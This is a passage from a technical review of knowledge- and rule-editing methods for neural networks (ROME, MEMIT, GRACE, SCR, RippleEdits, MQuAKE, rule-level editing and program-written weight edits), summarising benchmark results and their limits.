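The learned address depends on the whole request, so unlike ROME's key, it can distinguish two facts about the same subject. In a test with 16 competing relations for the same subject, the learned addresses picked the right relation 86% of the time, compared with 31% for the model's raw activations.

Li and colleagues tested ALOE on three models and three benchmarks, with 839 to 1,301 edits each. Edits succeeded on 95.5% to 99.9% of the exact edited requests, and locality was at least 98.1%. But the models answered only 22% to 47% of rephrased questions correctly, fewer than with the best weight-editing methods. In a sample from one model, the average gate value was 0.86 for original requests and 0.057 for rephrasings, so most rephrasings did not open the gate. ALOE is still subject to the conflict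 that Yan and colleagues described between stable and specific keys, and it favours locality.

### Facts as text

SCR, the retrieval method that did best in Ren and colleagues' tests, stores each fact as a sentence. He and colleagues designed it to use an ability that language models already have, which is to reason from information in their prompts:

1. A retriever compares the user's question with the stored sentences and returns the most similar ones.
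2. The language model checks whether any of them is relevant and picks the best.
3. If it finds one, the model answers with that sentence in its prompt. Otherwise it answers the question alone.

*Selective* refers to the second step. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that similar sentences are not always relevant. Without this step, a sentence about Ghana's capital could end up in the prompt for a question about Nigeria's.

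### A neural memory of symbolic facts

A fact memory combines the separate entries of a database with the vectors of a neural network. *Adaptable and Interpretable Neural Memory Over Symbolic Knowledge* (Verga, Sun and colleagues, 2021) builds one into a transformer that fills in blanks in text. The model learns a vector for every entity and relation in a database. Each entry's key combines the vectors of a subject and a relation, such as "Charles Darwin" and "born in". Its value is the set of matching answers, in this case "United Kingdom".

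To answer a question, the model turns the blank at the end into a query vector and retrieves the entries whose keys match it best. It averages their answers into a vector f and mixes this with its own prediction c:

q = λc + (1 − λ)f

where λ is the model's estimate of the probability that no stored fact applies. The answer is the entity whose vector is closest to q. The model learns to retrieve and mix during training, so the memory isn't a later addition to a network that has never used one.

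To test whether the model could use new facts, the researchers removed every fact that linked a test question's subject to its answer from both the training text and the memory. The model then answered 38.7% of one set of trivia questions correctly. Adding the facts to the memory, without retraining, raised this to 48.0%, about halfway to the 56.5% it scored when it had the facts throughout. On a second set, adding the facts closed about four-fifths of the gap.

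Replacing facts the model had already learned was a harder test. The researchers changed the answer to every trivia question to a plausible false one and rewrote the matching memory entries. The model gave the new answer 54.5% of the time. This rose to 70.3% when they also deleted every other entry that mentioned the question's subject or the old answer, though this also removed many true facts. *Facts as Experts* (Verga, Sun and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, reported only 30% with a different setup. The researchers attributed that result to conflict between the new entries and information stored in the weights during training.

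### Edit time, inference time and generalization

MEND is quick once its editor is trained. Meng and colleagues measured 98 seconds for 10,000 edits to GPT-J, compared with 12.3 hours for ROME. But each model needs its own editor, and training one for a large model takes up to a day on one GPU. GRACE took 0.13 seconds per edit in GPT-2 XL, and SCR only has to save a sentence. ALOE needs 25 optimization steps for each edit and up to 3,100 more for the whole set, so it suits a prepared list of corrections better than a stream of single ones.

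MEND adds no delay when the model answers questions, because it leaves only changed weights behind. GRACE made a small model 1.32 times slower, but the delay stayed the same as the codebook grew to about 4,500 entries. ALOE needs no separate search, but its layer computes every gate, so the amount of computation grows with the number of edits. SCR has to search its store, check the results and read a longer prompt. Ren and colleagues conclude that no method they tested is fast at both editing and answering.

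The methods differ most on rephrased questions. In Ren and colleagues' tests on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, after a single edit, the model answered 42% of them correctly with MEND, 5% with WISE, 3% with GRACE and 84% with SCR. The unedited model also scored 3%, so GRACE had no measurable effect on rephrased questions. After a series of edits, MEND's score fell to zero and SCR's rose to 90%.

Hartvigsen and colleagues had found that GRACE did generalize to new phrasings in their small model. One likely reason is that their series of edits included several phrasings of each question, which let a key's radius grow until it covered other phrasings.

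### What separate entries can and can't do

A ROME edit changes a matrix that processes every input, while a stored entry has an effect only when the model retrieves it. Someone editing the model can therefore delete a GRACE entry without changing the weights, or look up which entry produced an answer. Entries aren't fully independent, because adding one can shrink a neighbour's radius or lead the model to retrieve the new entry instead of the neighbour, but both changes are visible in the codebook.

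Separate entries should also make it easy to combine knowledge if the sources share a format. Two databases that use the same names for entities and relations can go into one fact memory, and any contradictions will appear under the same key. SCR's sentences work with any language model that can read them. A GRACE codebook is much less portable because its keys are activations from one layer of one model.

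However, storing a fact separately doesn't connect it to everything that follows from it. Hartvigsen and colleagues note that if someone uses GRACE to change a model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, its answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same. The stored value was optimized to produce one answer, and the original network hasn't learned to draw conclusions from it. The fact memory has a related limit. The model reads it once, after the last of its 12 layers, so no later layer can combine the retrieved fact with another one.

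SCR puts the new fact at the start of the computation, where every layer can use it. On questions that required reasoning from an edited fact, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 45% with SCR. With GRACE it scored 4%, about the same as without any edits. But SCR can only supply facts that someone has put in the store. He et al. point out that an editor who records a new US president is unlikely to add which school the president's grandchild attends.

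## Whether an edit reaches its consequences

An edit that changes Nigeria's capital from Lagos to Abuja should also change a model's answers to related questions outside the edit. The model should name Nigeria as the country whose capital is Abuja, give the same capital for "the Federal Republic of Nigeria", and stop placing the capital on the coast. To name the capital of the country where the writer Wole Soyinka was born, the model has to combine the edited fact with the fact that he was born in Nigeria.

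Some consequences are hard for a ROME edit to reach because the edit depends on the subject's name, and a reversed question contains "Abuja" instead of "Nigeria". After a ROME edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a GPT model still completed "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with "Colosseum" and still named the Eiffel Tower as the famous tower in Paris. An edit can also fail when the prompt describes the subject instead of naming it. After an edit that made French the mother tongue of Jeff Bezos, the model answered "French" when the prompt used his name but "Spanish" when it used "the founder of Amazon".

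### Two benchmarks for consequences

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the changes that follow from an edit its ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has about 5,000 edits and six kinds of test. For an edit that gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, the tests are:

| Test | What the edited model should answer |
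|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's sibling is Prince |
| Composition with the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Composition with another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
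| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

The tests cover only facts within two steps of the edited subject or answer, because some edits affect too many facts to check. An edit that moves Rome from Italy to France, for instance, would change the country of everything in the city.

Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models. The methods changed the edited facts but often failed the ripple tests. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best but still left much room for improvement. Larger models handled ripple effects better. Edits to frequently mentioned entities led to more logical errors.

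*MQuAKE* (2023) focuses on multi-hop questions, which chain several facts. According to *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025), its main subset has 1,000 cases each for chains of two, three and four facts, with three wordings per case. Another subset has 1,868 real-world changes, mostly with two-fact questions.

In GPT-J, every method except fine-tuning made these real changes almost perfectly, yet accuracy on the multi-hop questions fell well below that of the unedited model. Accuracy rose substantially when the edited model wrote out the intermediate facts before answering. *MQuAKE* concludes that edited models have trouble using new facts internally but can use them once they have written them out.

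A model can also reach the correct final answer after getting an intermediate answer wrong. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore introduced a stricter score that counts a question as solved only if the final answer and every intermediate answer are correct.

### Reasoning in steps

Written reasoning helps because it splits one hard question into several easy ones. Once the model has written "Soyinka was born in Nigeria", the edited subject's name is in the text and ROME's edit can take effect. Once it has written "Abuja", it can use what it already knows about Abuja to answer a further question about the capital. Reversed questions benefit less because nothing in them prompts the model to write the edited subject's name.

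Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* that researchers have been testing for the consequences of edits in the wrong way. In most portability tests, the model must complete a sentence such as "The name of the position held by the father of Thomas Davis Lamb is", with no room for reasoning. An edit passes only if the change to one answer carries over directly to another.

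An edit alone can't guarantee that the model also changes what follows from the edited fact. Two edited models could both give Abuja as Nigeria's capital, but when asked where a new ambassador would be posted, one could answer Abuja and the other Lagos. Both satisfy the edit request, so the request gives no reason to prefer either. The result depends on the original weights, the editing method and even minor settings. In Llama 3.1 8B, Ye and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 0.5 to 0.01 in MEMIT's search for new values. With this change, MEMIT outperformed MEMIT-LTI, a version with three sets of added constraints against overfitting, on every measure they compared.

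Their alternative treats each relation as a function. An edit changes one function so that

φ_capital(Nigeria) = Abuja

while another function, such as φ_region, still maps Abuja to the region that contains it. If the model can apply one function to the other's output, it can work out the region of Nigeria's capital without having stored that answer.

To test this, they edited four models and asked multi-hop questions as a user would in a chat, with no instructions to reason step by step. Another language model graded how well the answers agreed with the edited facts, from 0 to 100. ROME scored 55.0 in Llama 3.1 8B, 64.6 in Mistral 7B and 65.8 in Qwen3.5-9B, while the unedited models scored between 3.4 and 6.4. MEMIT did almost as well as ROME.

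Although the average was 65.8, the edited Qwen model got full marks on 56.7% of questions and zero on 24.2%, so it tended to use the new fact completely or not at all. Of its correct answers, 81.3% went through the steps in order.

These results substantially weaken the older claim that ROME and MEMIT edits hardly ever reach their consequences. But the edits also affected answers they should not have changed. When asked for other facts about the edited subject, the ROME-edited Qwen model preferred the newly inserted answer to the correct one in 67% of cases. A user who gets a well-reasoned answer about Nigeria's capital may therefore also be told that Abuja is the country's largest city.

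### Training a model to use edits

CoT2Edit, a method that Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, introduced, trains the model to reason from new facts and keeps the facts themselves outside the weights:

1. A language model writes step-by-step solutions to questions about edited facts, using part of MQuAKE and a version of it with the facts embedded in ordinary prose. The researchers discard solutions with wrong answers.
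2. The model that will receive the edits trains on about 2,000 of these solutions.
3. It then practises on these and about 10,000 further synthetic examples with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers in the right format.
4. When a user asks a question, a retriever finds the most similar stored edit and adds it to the prompt.

After this single round of training, adding a fact only requires saving it in the store. The multi-hop accuracies on MQuAKE, in percent, were:

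| Method | Llama 3 8B | Falcon3-10B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.4 | 65.2 | 70.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 71.7 | 76.7 |
| EditCoT (a second model supplies the reasoning) | 78.7 | 81.1 | 83.8 |
| CoT2Edit | 92.0 | 92.7 | 92.2 |

CoT2Edit's lead is large, but Fu and colleagues had trained it on the same kind of question. They used MQuAKE's first 2,000 entries for training and later ones for testing, after removing overlapping entities and relations. The formula for this score also conditions the answer on the supporting facts, so the score seems to measure reasoning from supplied facts more than recall. This may partly explain why AlphaEdit scores so much higher here than its 8.6% portability after Ren and colleagues' long series of edits.

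Compared with retrieval alone, the training raised success on edited questions from 59.3% to 93.2% on ZsRE in Llama 3 8B, but lowered locality from 100% to 73.1%. A model that has learned to rely on retrieved facts may also rely on them when they are irrelevant.

### Edits that must work together

Answering some questions requires combining several edits, a task known as compositional editing. Suppose an editor teaches a model that a newly discovered disease causes fever, and later that it causes loss of taste. A user who asks for the disease's symptoms should get both.

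This differs from a multi-hop question because neither fact leads to the other, and the model has to combine them in one answer. ROME is badly suited to this because both edits share a key, so the later symptom tends to replace the earlier one. GRACE is similarly limited because it returns only the nearest entry in its codebook.

Facts stored as text are easier to combine if the system retrieves all of them. SCR selects only the best sentence and CoT2Edit only the most similar edit, so either could miss a symptom. Retrieving more sentences would help, but the system would also have to determine whether a new fact adds to an old one, as a second symptom does, or replaces it, as a new capital does. The preservation test in RippleEdits covers part of this problem by checking that adding a new sibling doesn't erase the existing ones.

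Some MQuAKE questions depend on more than one edited fact. Every method's multi-hop accuracy fell further as the number of simultaneous edits rose from one to thousands.

### Tests that give away part of the answer

We need to know whether an edit worked before we can ask whether it reaches its consequences. The usual tests overstate how well edits work, partly because they use teacher forcing. Suppose the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model begins with "Juan". The test replaces "Juan" with "Horacio" before the model predicts the next word, so the model can get half marks by adding "Coppola", even though a user would have seen only a wrong name.

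Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such help matters. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets, and edited models to correct the models' wrong answers. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, six editing methods had an average success rate of 38.5% when the model wrote its own answers, against about 96% in the usual tests.

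They then changed the test one step at a time, using 3,000 of the questions and Llama 3 8B. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the scores are in percent:

| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Task instructions in the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| The model's own earlier tokens as input | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| A language model as the judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
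| The model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

Removing teacher forcing lowered scores by 8 to 14 points. Letting the model generate until it stopped on its own lowered them more, by 18 to 23 points, because the usual test cuts the answer off at the correct length. Without that cutoff, a model might give the right answer and then contradict it, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". It might also keep repeating the right name, which is a fault in the output but weak evidence that the edit failed.

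Yang and colleagues didn't test multi-hop questions, but Ye and colleagues point out that standard portability tests also use teacher forcing. This supplies part of the answer, which makes a model look better than it is. The tests also demand the answer at once, which hides what the model could have worked out in steps. These faults bias scores in opposite directions, so older portability scores are a poor guide to how an edited model would behave in a conversation.

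### Suppressed or overwritten?

One explanation for missing consequences is that ROME and MEMIT leave the old fact in place and only keep the model from using it. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Findings of ACL 2026) argues for this using a mask K, a grid of zeros and ones the same size as the edited weight matrix Ŵ. Multiplying the two entry by entry (Ŵ ⊙ K) removes the weights where K is zero and keeps the rest.

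The researchers trained one mask on 3,000 different ROME edits, each with its own edited matrix. Training kept the model's predictions close to the original ones, as measured by KL divergence, and penalized the mask in two cases:

- if the old answer's log-probability didn't exceed the new answer's by at least 3
- if the mask deleted more than 10% of the weights

The mask also worked on kinds of relation absent from its training. Across 1,000 edits from ten such kinds, it made the old answer more likely than the new one for 77% of them in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama 3.2 3B. The mask can't have memorized these old answers, so the model must have retained them. This fits Hochman and colleagues' finding that models can often retrieve a fact through more than one set of layers.

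To see how the edits work, the researchers measured how much each layer contributed to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's contribution about 35 times larger than normal, and attention in later layers added much more support for the new answer. The later MLP layers contributed roughly as much as before. Applying the mask removed most of the extra contribution from attention. The researchers conclude that edits succeed because the attention layers pick up the amplified signal, which outweighs the old fact.

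They also kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits. ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, which they take as proof that edits need the masked weights. The drop is strong evidence that the weights matter to ROME, but "need" is too strong because more than a third of the edits still worked. Deleting any tenth of a layer's weights could also make editing harder, and a random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from that.

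The paper also says that suppression explains why edits don't spread to related facts, but it didn't test any related facts, and the explanation doesn't follow from the mask results. Even if an edit completely erased "Lagos" as Nigeria's capital, the model would still answer that ambassadors to Nigeria work in Lagos if it had learned that separately. A suppressed fact also need not block reasoning, since ROME edits often reached multi-hop answers in the chat tests by Ye and colleagues.

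### Which other beliefs should change?

It is often unclear what should follow from an edit. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) connects editing to belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. Its example is an edit that makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The new fact rules out the old combination of nationalities but doesn't determine which part of it to give up.

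Ordinary edits raise the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the edit leaves the new home unspecified. Cohen and colleagues suggest that changing Lionel Messi's team might change his country of residence, but a player can live in one country and play in another. Such consequences are only probable, and their probability depends on what else the model has learned.

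A typical edit request, such as "The Space Needle is in London", also comes with no source or evidence, so it's unclear whether the model should accept the claim, doubt it or read it as fiction. A language model may not even have one set of beliefs to revise, since it learned from many writers who disagreed with one another.

Hase and colleagues state the evidence explicitly and compare the edited model with a Bayesian reference model, which uses the rules of probability to revise how likely each fact is. They used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to build an artificial world in which some facts make others more likely. For example, where people studied affects their probable occupation. They then trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on sentences about this world and fitted the Bayesian model to the same sentences.

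The Bayesian model counts observations. If n_o sentences give o as a person's school, its probability is

P(o) = (1 + n_o) / Σ(1 + n_j)

where the sum runs over all possible schools. To predict an occupation, the model averages over the schools:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) · P(school)

Suppose there are only two schools, and eight sentences place Ada at the architecture school while two place her at the law school. The probability that she studied architecture is 9/12, or 0.75. If 70% of the architecture school's graduates and 10% of the law school's become architects, the probability that Ada is an architect is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.55.

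Now an edit places Ada at the law school. The probability that she is an architect then depends on how much evidence the edit represents. It falls to about 0.35 if the edit counts as ten new sentences, and to about 0.11 if it counts as 1,000. Hase and colleagues counted an edit as either 1,000 sentences or the smallest number that made the new fact at least 95% likely, which for Ada would be 168.

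With this standard, they could score consequences that are likely but not certain. They edited the transformer by fine-tuning it with rank-one updates, and it learned the requested facts perfectly. But where an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, the transformer gave the new answer only 1% of the time. It also failed a simpler consistency test. In one example, it completed a sentence with a person's new school but did not rate as likely the statement that this sentence "is true".

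The 1% comes from one editing method and a small model with weak logical ability, and the researchers expect that a larger model might do better. The standard is also easier to define in their world than in ours, because they decided in advance which facts depend on which. Someone who corrects a real model could record the source and strength of the evidence for each new fact, but would still have to decide which other facts it affects. A reference book can settle most of those questions for Nigeria's capital, but for Obama and Trudeau the editor also has to specify the nationality.

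## Editing a general rule instead of a single fact

A fact such as Nigeria's capital has some consequences, but a rule is useful only for what it implies about particular cases. *RuleEdit* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a law under which any driver with a breath alcohol level between 0.20% and 0.80% loses their licence for six months and pays a $1,000 fine. If the penalty changes, an edited model should give the new penalty for every level in that range, such as 0.56%, even though no editor could list them all. Its answer for a driver at 0.10% should stay the same.

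A rule also comes in several forms. A model may have learned the geometric mean as a formula, √(ab), as a description ("the square root of the product") and as worked examples (the geometric mean of 16 and 9 is 12). After an edit, all of these have to agree. Elhelo and colleagues found that a model can learn the same fact separately for different question formats, so an edited model could well state the new formula but still calculate with the old one.

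### Teaching a classifier to treat snow as road

Early work on edits this broad used image classifiers. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues made a classifier treat snowy roads as ordinary roads. The classifier, VGG16, had learned to name objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The edit needed one example:

1. Take a photograph of a police van, mark the road in it, and make a copy with snow in place of the road.
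2. Run both images through the network. The keys are the edited layer's inputs at the marked places in the snowy copy, and the values are its outputs at the same places in the original.
3. Make a rank-one change to the layer so that the snowy keys produce the ordinary road's values.

The researchers searched for the new weights numerically, as Bau and colleagues had done with image generators. After the edit, later layers receive the signal for a road, whatever vehicle is on it. The edit does not use the label "police van".

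The edit improved accuracy across several classes on real photographs of fire engines, school buses and other objects in snow, while fine-tuning on the same single example didn't help. It did little damage elsewhere. On the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three more mistakes.

Another edit removed an unwanted rule from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP would call household objects iPods if they had a piece of paper reading "iPod" stuck to them. The edit mapped the written word to a blank area, which fixed the errors on all six test images. Fine-tuning also fixed many of them, but the model then tended to link the word "iPod" to the object in the training image, or to recognize real iPods less well.

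For a larger test, Santurkar and colleagues used other networks to find objects in photographs and change their appearance, for example by giving wheels a wooden texture. Editing with three examples from one class reduced errors in other classes, often by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning helped with the class in the examples but usually caused more errors in other classes than it fixed.

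Many errors remained, though, and the method needed more than three images because the researchers chose the layer and other settings by testing them on further altered images, including some from the other classes. Anyone editing a rule also has to decide whether it should hold everywhere. Treating snow as road makes sense for vehicles but would be a mistake for a class that people recognize by its snow.

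### Using attribution to choose the layer

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* introduces a way to choose which layer to edit, using a single pair of images. The edits correct bad rules that a network learned from flawed training data. In one kind of attack, someone adds a small patch to some training images and labels them all "tench", a kind of fish. The trained network then classifies any image with the patch as a tench. To correct this, an editor takes the key from a patched image x̃ and the value from the same image without the patch, x.

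To compare layers, the method moves gradually from x̃ to x and measures how much each feature i in layer l contributes to the change in the network's output:

Mᵢ = (f_l(x)ᵢ − f_l(x̃)ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂f_l,ᵢ dα

Here f is the network's output, f_l is the output of layer l, and α runs from 0 at the patched image to 1 at the clean one. The contributions in every layer add up to the same total, f(x) − f(x̃), so the total can't be used to choose a layer. The method therefore combines the contributions with C⁻¹k*, the direction that a rank-one edit would respond to, and picks the layer where ‖M(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ‖ is largest. It edits that layer, scores all the layers again and repeats until the network treats both images alike or its overall accuracy falls too far.

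Hase and colleagues showed that finding where a model stores a fact helps little in deciding where to edit it. This score is more promising because it estimates the effect of an edit, though only roughly, since the length of C⁻¹k* also depends on the scale of a layer's activations.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Attack success is how often the patch still fools the network, in percent:

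| Method | Cleaned images used | Overall accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 93.67 | 99.94 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 90.83 | 73.07 |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.58 | 13.22 |
| Rank-one edit to the last layer | 1 | 92.93 | 2.57 |
| Rank-one edits to chosen layers | 1 | 93.65 | 1.34 |
| Rank-one edits to chosen layers | 20 | 93.61 | 0.26 |

Most of the improvement over fine-tuning comes from the rank-one edit itself, since editing the last layer already stopped nearly all the attacks. On ImageNet, with one cleaned image, choosing which layers to edit instead of editing the last one cut attack success from 3.01% to 1.61% but lowered accuracy by about one point.

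The method also worked on a medical dataset in which coloured patches appeared only beside harmless skin lesions. The original classifier recognized 87.5% of harmless lesions in photographs with a patch and 61.5% in those without. After an edit based on ten cleaned images, the figures were 62.5% and 61.0%. The classifier had stopped relying on the patch but was no better at judging the lesions.

In all these cases, the network already responds correctly to some image, and that image supplies the value for the edit. An editor teaching a language model a new law has no such value to copy.

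### Rules and their instances in language models

Zhou and colleagues define rule-level editing as changing a rule so that the answers to its instances also change, without an editor having to list those instances. Their benchmark has about 23,000 rules from law, medicine and history, with roughly 5 to 13 instances each. In the medical part, for example, a model should apply an edited rule about a class of drugs to each drug in that class.

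The researchers edited LLaMA-2-7B one rule at a time. After 100 edits drawn from all three fields, the scores, which measure word overlap with the right answer in percent, were:

| Method | Rule as stated | Rule rephrased | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 6.1 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| MEND | 11.7 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| GRACE | 94.0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| RTE | 44.7 | 40.7 | 44.3 |

ROME's low scores mostly show the damage that many edits do. After only three edits, it scored 85.9% on the rules and 95.3% on their instances, though in a separate test on legal rules it scored 12.9% and 5.9%, also after three edits. GRACE shows the difficulty with rules more clearly, because it almost always recalled the stated rule but almost never applied it.

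RTE, or Rule-Transfer Editing, is the researchers' own method. It leaves the language model's weights alone and keeps the rules in an added memory:

1. A smaller network compresses each rule into a few vectors and stores them.
2. When a question arrives, another network compares it with the stored rules and blends the relevant ones.
3. The language model's attention layers read the blend as if it were extra text before the question.

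RTE is better balanced than the other methods but still gets less than half the maximum score. Its training also included instances of other rules, so that training covered the skill the benchmark tests.

### Where a model keeps the forms of a rule

Another benchmark called RuleEdit, from 2026, tests whether the different forms of a rule agree after an edit. It contained 80 geometry rules, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, extended it to 200 rules from mathematics and physics. Each edit replaces a true rule with a false one, so that a model can't pass by using what it already knows. For the geometric mean, the new versions are:

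- formula: G = √(a + b)
- description: "taking the square root of the sum of the numbers"
- instance: for 16 and 9, G = √(16 + 9) = 5

The researchers first ran causal tracing on the true rules in four models. Formulas and descriptions had their strongest effects in early layers, and instances had theirs in middle layers. The peaks were at layers 2–4 and 13–15 in GPT-J, and at layers 7–9 and 15–16 in LLaMA-3-8B. The two Qwen models had peaks close to GPT-J's.

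Their method, DMLE, therefore makes two MEMIT-style updates, one to the early layers for both formulas and descriptions, and one to the middle layers for instances.

Across GPT-J and the two Qwen models, DMLE beat MEMIT by an average of 69 percentage points on rule understanding, which measures agreement between the forms, and by 29 points on applying the rule to numbers. But the comparison favours DMLE, because MEMIT edited each form independently, while DMLE put all three into the same model. Intermediate versions of the method, tested in Qwen2-7B, help to separate the causes (scores in percent):

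| Edit | Rule understanding | Applying the rule |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, one form at a time | 19.6 | 39.9 |
| All three forms, same layers | 82.5 | 50.6 |
| All three forms, layers chosen by tracing | 84.9 | 63.9 |
| DMLE (also combines formula and description) | 87.6 | 64.6 |

Editing all the forms produced about 63 of the 68 points gained on rule understanding. This makes the high score less impressive, because a model just edited with the description only needs to recall it. The choice of layers mattered more for applying the rule, where it accounts for most of the remaining improvement. This is better support for tracing than Hase and colleagues found for single facts.

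GPT-J's sample answers were uneven. One edit changed the law of refraction from n₁ sin θ₁ = n₂ sin θ₂ to n₁ − sin θ₁ = n₂ − sin θ₂. Given n₁ = 1.5, sin θ₁ = 0.5 and n₂ = 1.2, the edited model correctly answered 0.2, but it gave a wrong formula when asked for the law in new wording. After the geometric-mean edit, the model correctly worked out √(12 + 13) = 5, although 5 was also the answer in the edited example. When asked for the arithmetic mean, it began to talk about the geometric mean.

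DMLE was weaker in LLaMA-3-8B, where it scored 45.9% on rule understanding and 41.2% on applying the rule. Only 54.2% of its edits worked as stated, compared with 95.2% for putting the new rule in the prompt. However, prompting scored only 38.6% on applying the rule, so stating a rule correctly did not mean the model could apply it.

### Writing a rule into the weights as a program

Wang and colleagues gave the editing method statements and an example of each rule and let it find the new weights by least squares. In *WeightCode*, a language model works from the rule itself. Claude Opus 5.5 studies a smaller network and writes a program p that computes the new weights directly:

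W′ = p(W, I)

where W is the network's current weights and I is the available knowledge of the task, such as a grammar. The program can run the network and calculate averages or singular value decompositions, but it can't train by gradient descent. The edited network then runs without Claude.

The clearest test uses SCAN, a small artificial language of commands such as "jump twice", which a network translates into a sequence of actions. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on many combinations of "walk", "look" and "run", but only on "jump" by itself. It mistranslated every command that combined "jump" with other words.

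The program fixed this by changing 257 weights. It set the 128 numbers in the input vector for "jump" to the average of the vectors for "walk", "look" and "run". It also wrote a new row of 128 weights and one bias for the jump action in the output layer.

This works because the network already knows how to combine the other three verbs. The output layer gives each action a score

s_a = w_a · h + b_a

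where h is the vector arriving from the layers below. With the averaged input, h lies near the centre of the vectors that the other three verbs produce, where none of their actions clearly wins. The new row w and bias b make the jump action win there and lose elsewhere.

Exact matches on the new commands rose from 0.0% to 99.8%, and results on the old commands did not change. Neither half of the edit was enough on its own. With only the new input vector, the network treated "jump" as one of the other verbs and scored 0%. With only the new output weights, it scored 26.9%.

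Claude had a lot of help. It received the full grammar, 64 old commands with answers, the training example for "jump" and access to all the weights. It could also check up to eight candidate edits on a third of the official test commands, and the final test excluded that third. Each check showed how many new and old commands the edit had fixed or broken. The researchers kept the best candidate that broke no more than five of 1,000 old commands. Sessions on SCAN and similar tasks cost between $5 and $13.

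Fine-tuning on the same few examples improved the score by at most 1.2 points. But fine-tuning on many commands generated from the grammar raised it to 99.6%, also without hurting performance on the old commands. The program's advantage is therefore that its edit is smaller, since fine-tuning changed 152,718 weights.

The "jump" edit is also closer to adding a word than to changing a rule, because the network already had the rules for combining verbs. A harder test was teaching "around right" to a network that knew only "around left". The program found the difference between the network's representations of right and left turns, then added rank-one changes in that direction to three attention layers. These edits changed 25,056 weights and raised exact matches from 17.6% to 89.6%, while fine-tuning on generated commands reached 100%.

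In a further experiment, the network had nothing suitable to reuse. Claude had to add a new symbol-swapping operation to a transformer that had learned eight others, and its program stored the operation as a lookup table in 16 little-used MLP neurons. The new operation worked on all short inputs when used alone, but only 5.95% of the time when combined with an old one. Fine-tuning on examples generated from the same rule scored 100% in both cases.

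### Larger edits to vision models

The *WeightCode* researchers also used programs to help image classifiers cope with noise and low contrast. In these tests Claude worked mainly from examples, 64 corrupted images and 64 clean ones with labels, so they are less a test of writing rules than of whether written edits can compete with training. Eight fine-tuning methods received the same images and the same number of checks. The figures are net gains in percentage points, meaning the gain on corrupted images plus the change on clean ones:

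| Network and corruption | Program | Best fine-tuning, limited damage | Best fine-tuning, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-18, noise | 10.5 and 17.6 | 8.7 | not tested |
| ImageNet ResNet-18, low contrast | 8.8 and 14.3 | 3.4 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 ViT-Lite, noise | 32.8 | 22.8 | 29.1 |
| CIFAR-10 ViT-Lite, low contrast | 16.5 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, noise | 35.2 | 9.5 | 30.2 |
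| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, low contrast | 21.3 | 10.0 | 26.7 |

The limit allowed an edit to lose at most 0.5% of the clean images used in the checks. Programs did better than fine-tuning in every row under this limit. Without it, fine-tuning did better in one case but lost 2.3 points on clean images. More data also narrows the gap. For noise in ViT-Lite, a small vision transformer, fine-tuning matched the program within the limit once it had 4,096 corrupted images and as many clean ones. Programs also varied between sessions, and two of the ten that Claude wrote for ViT-Lite networks did worse than the best fine-tuning.

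The successful noise program is easy to read. Claude found that noise shifts the network's internal vectors in a consistent direction. Its program turned a few nearly idle neurons into gates that detect the shift and subtract it. The main gate opened on 99.5% of noisy image patches and 0.5% of clean ones. Removing all the gates returned the network to its original accuracy.

The program can also be used on other networks. On five separately trained ViT-Lite networks, it kept 87% of its original gain because it measured each network afresh, while copying the weight changes directly gave no gain. Programs can still interfere with one another. When the researchers ran a contrast program on a network that already had the noise edit, the program took over the neurons that held the main noise gate because they were idle on clean images. Of 4,000 noisy images, the network then misclassified 1,224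 that it had previously classified correctly. New contrast programs written for the edited network avoided those neurons.

### Rules that nobody can state

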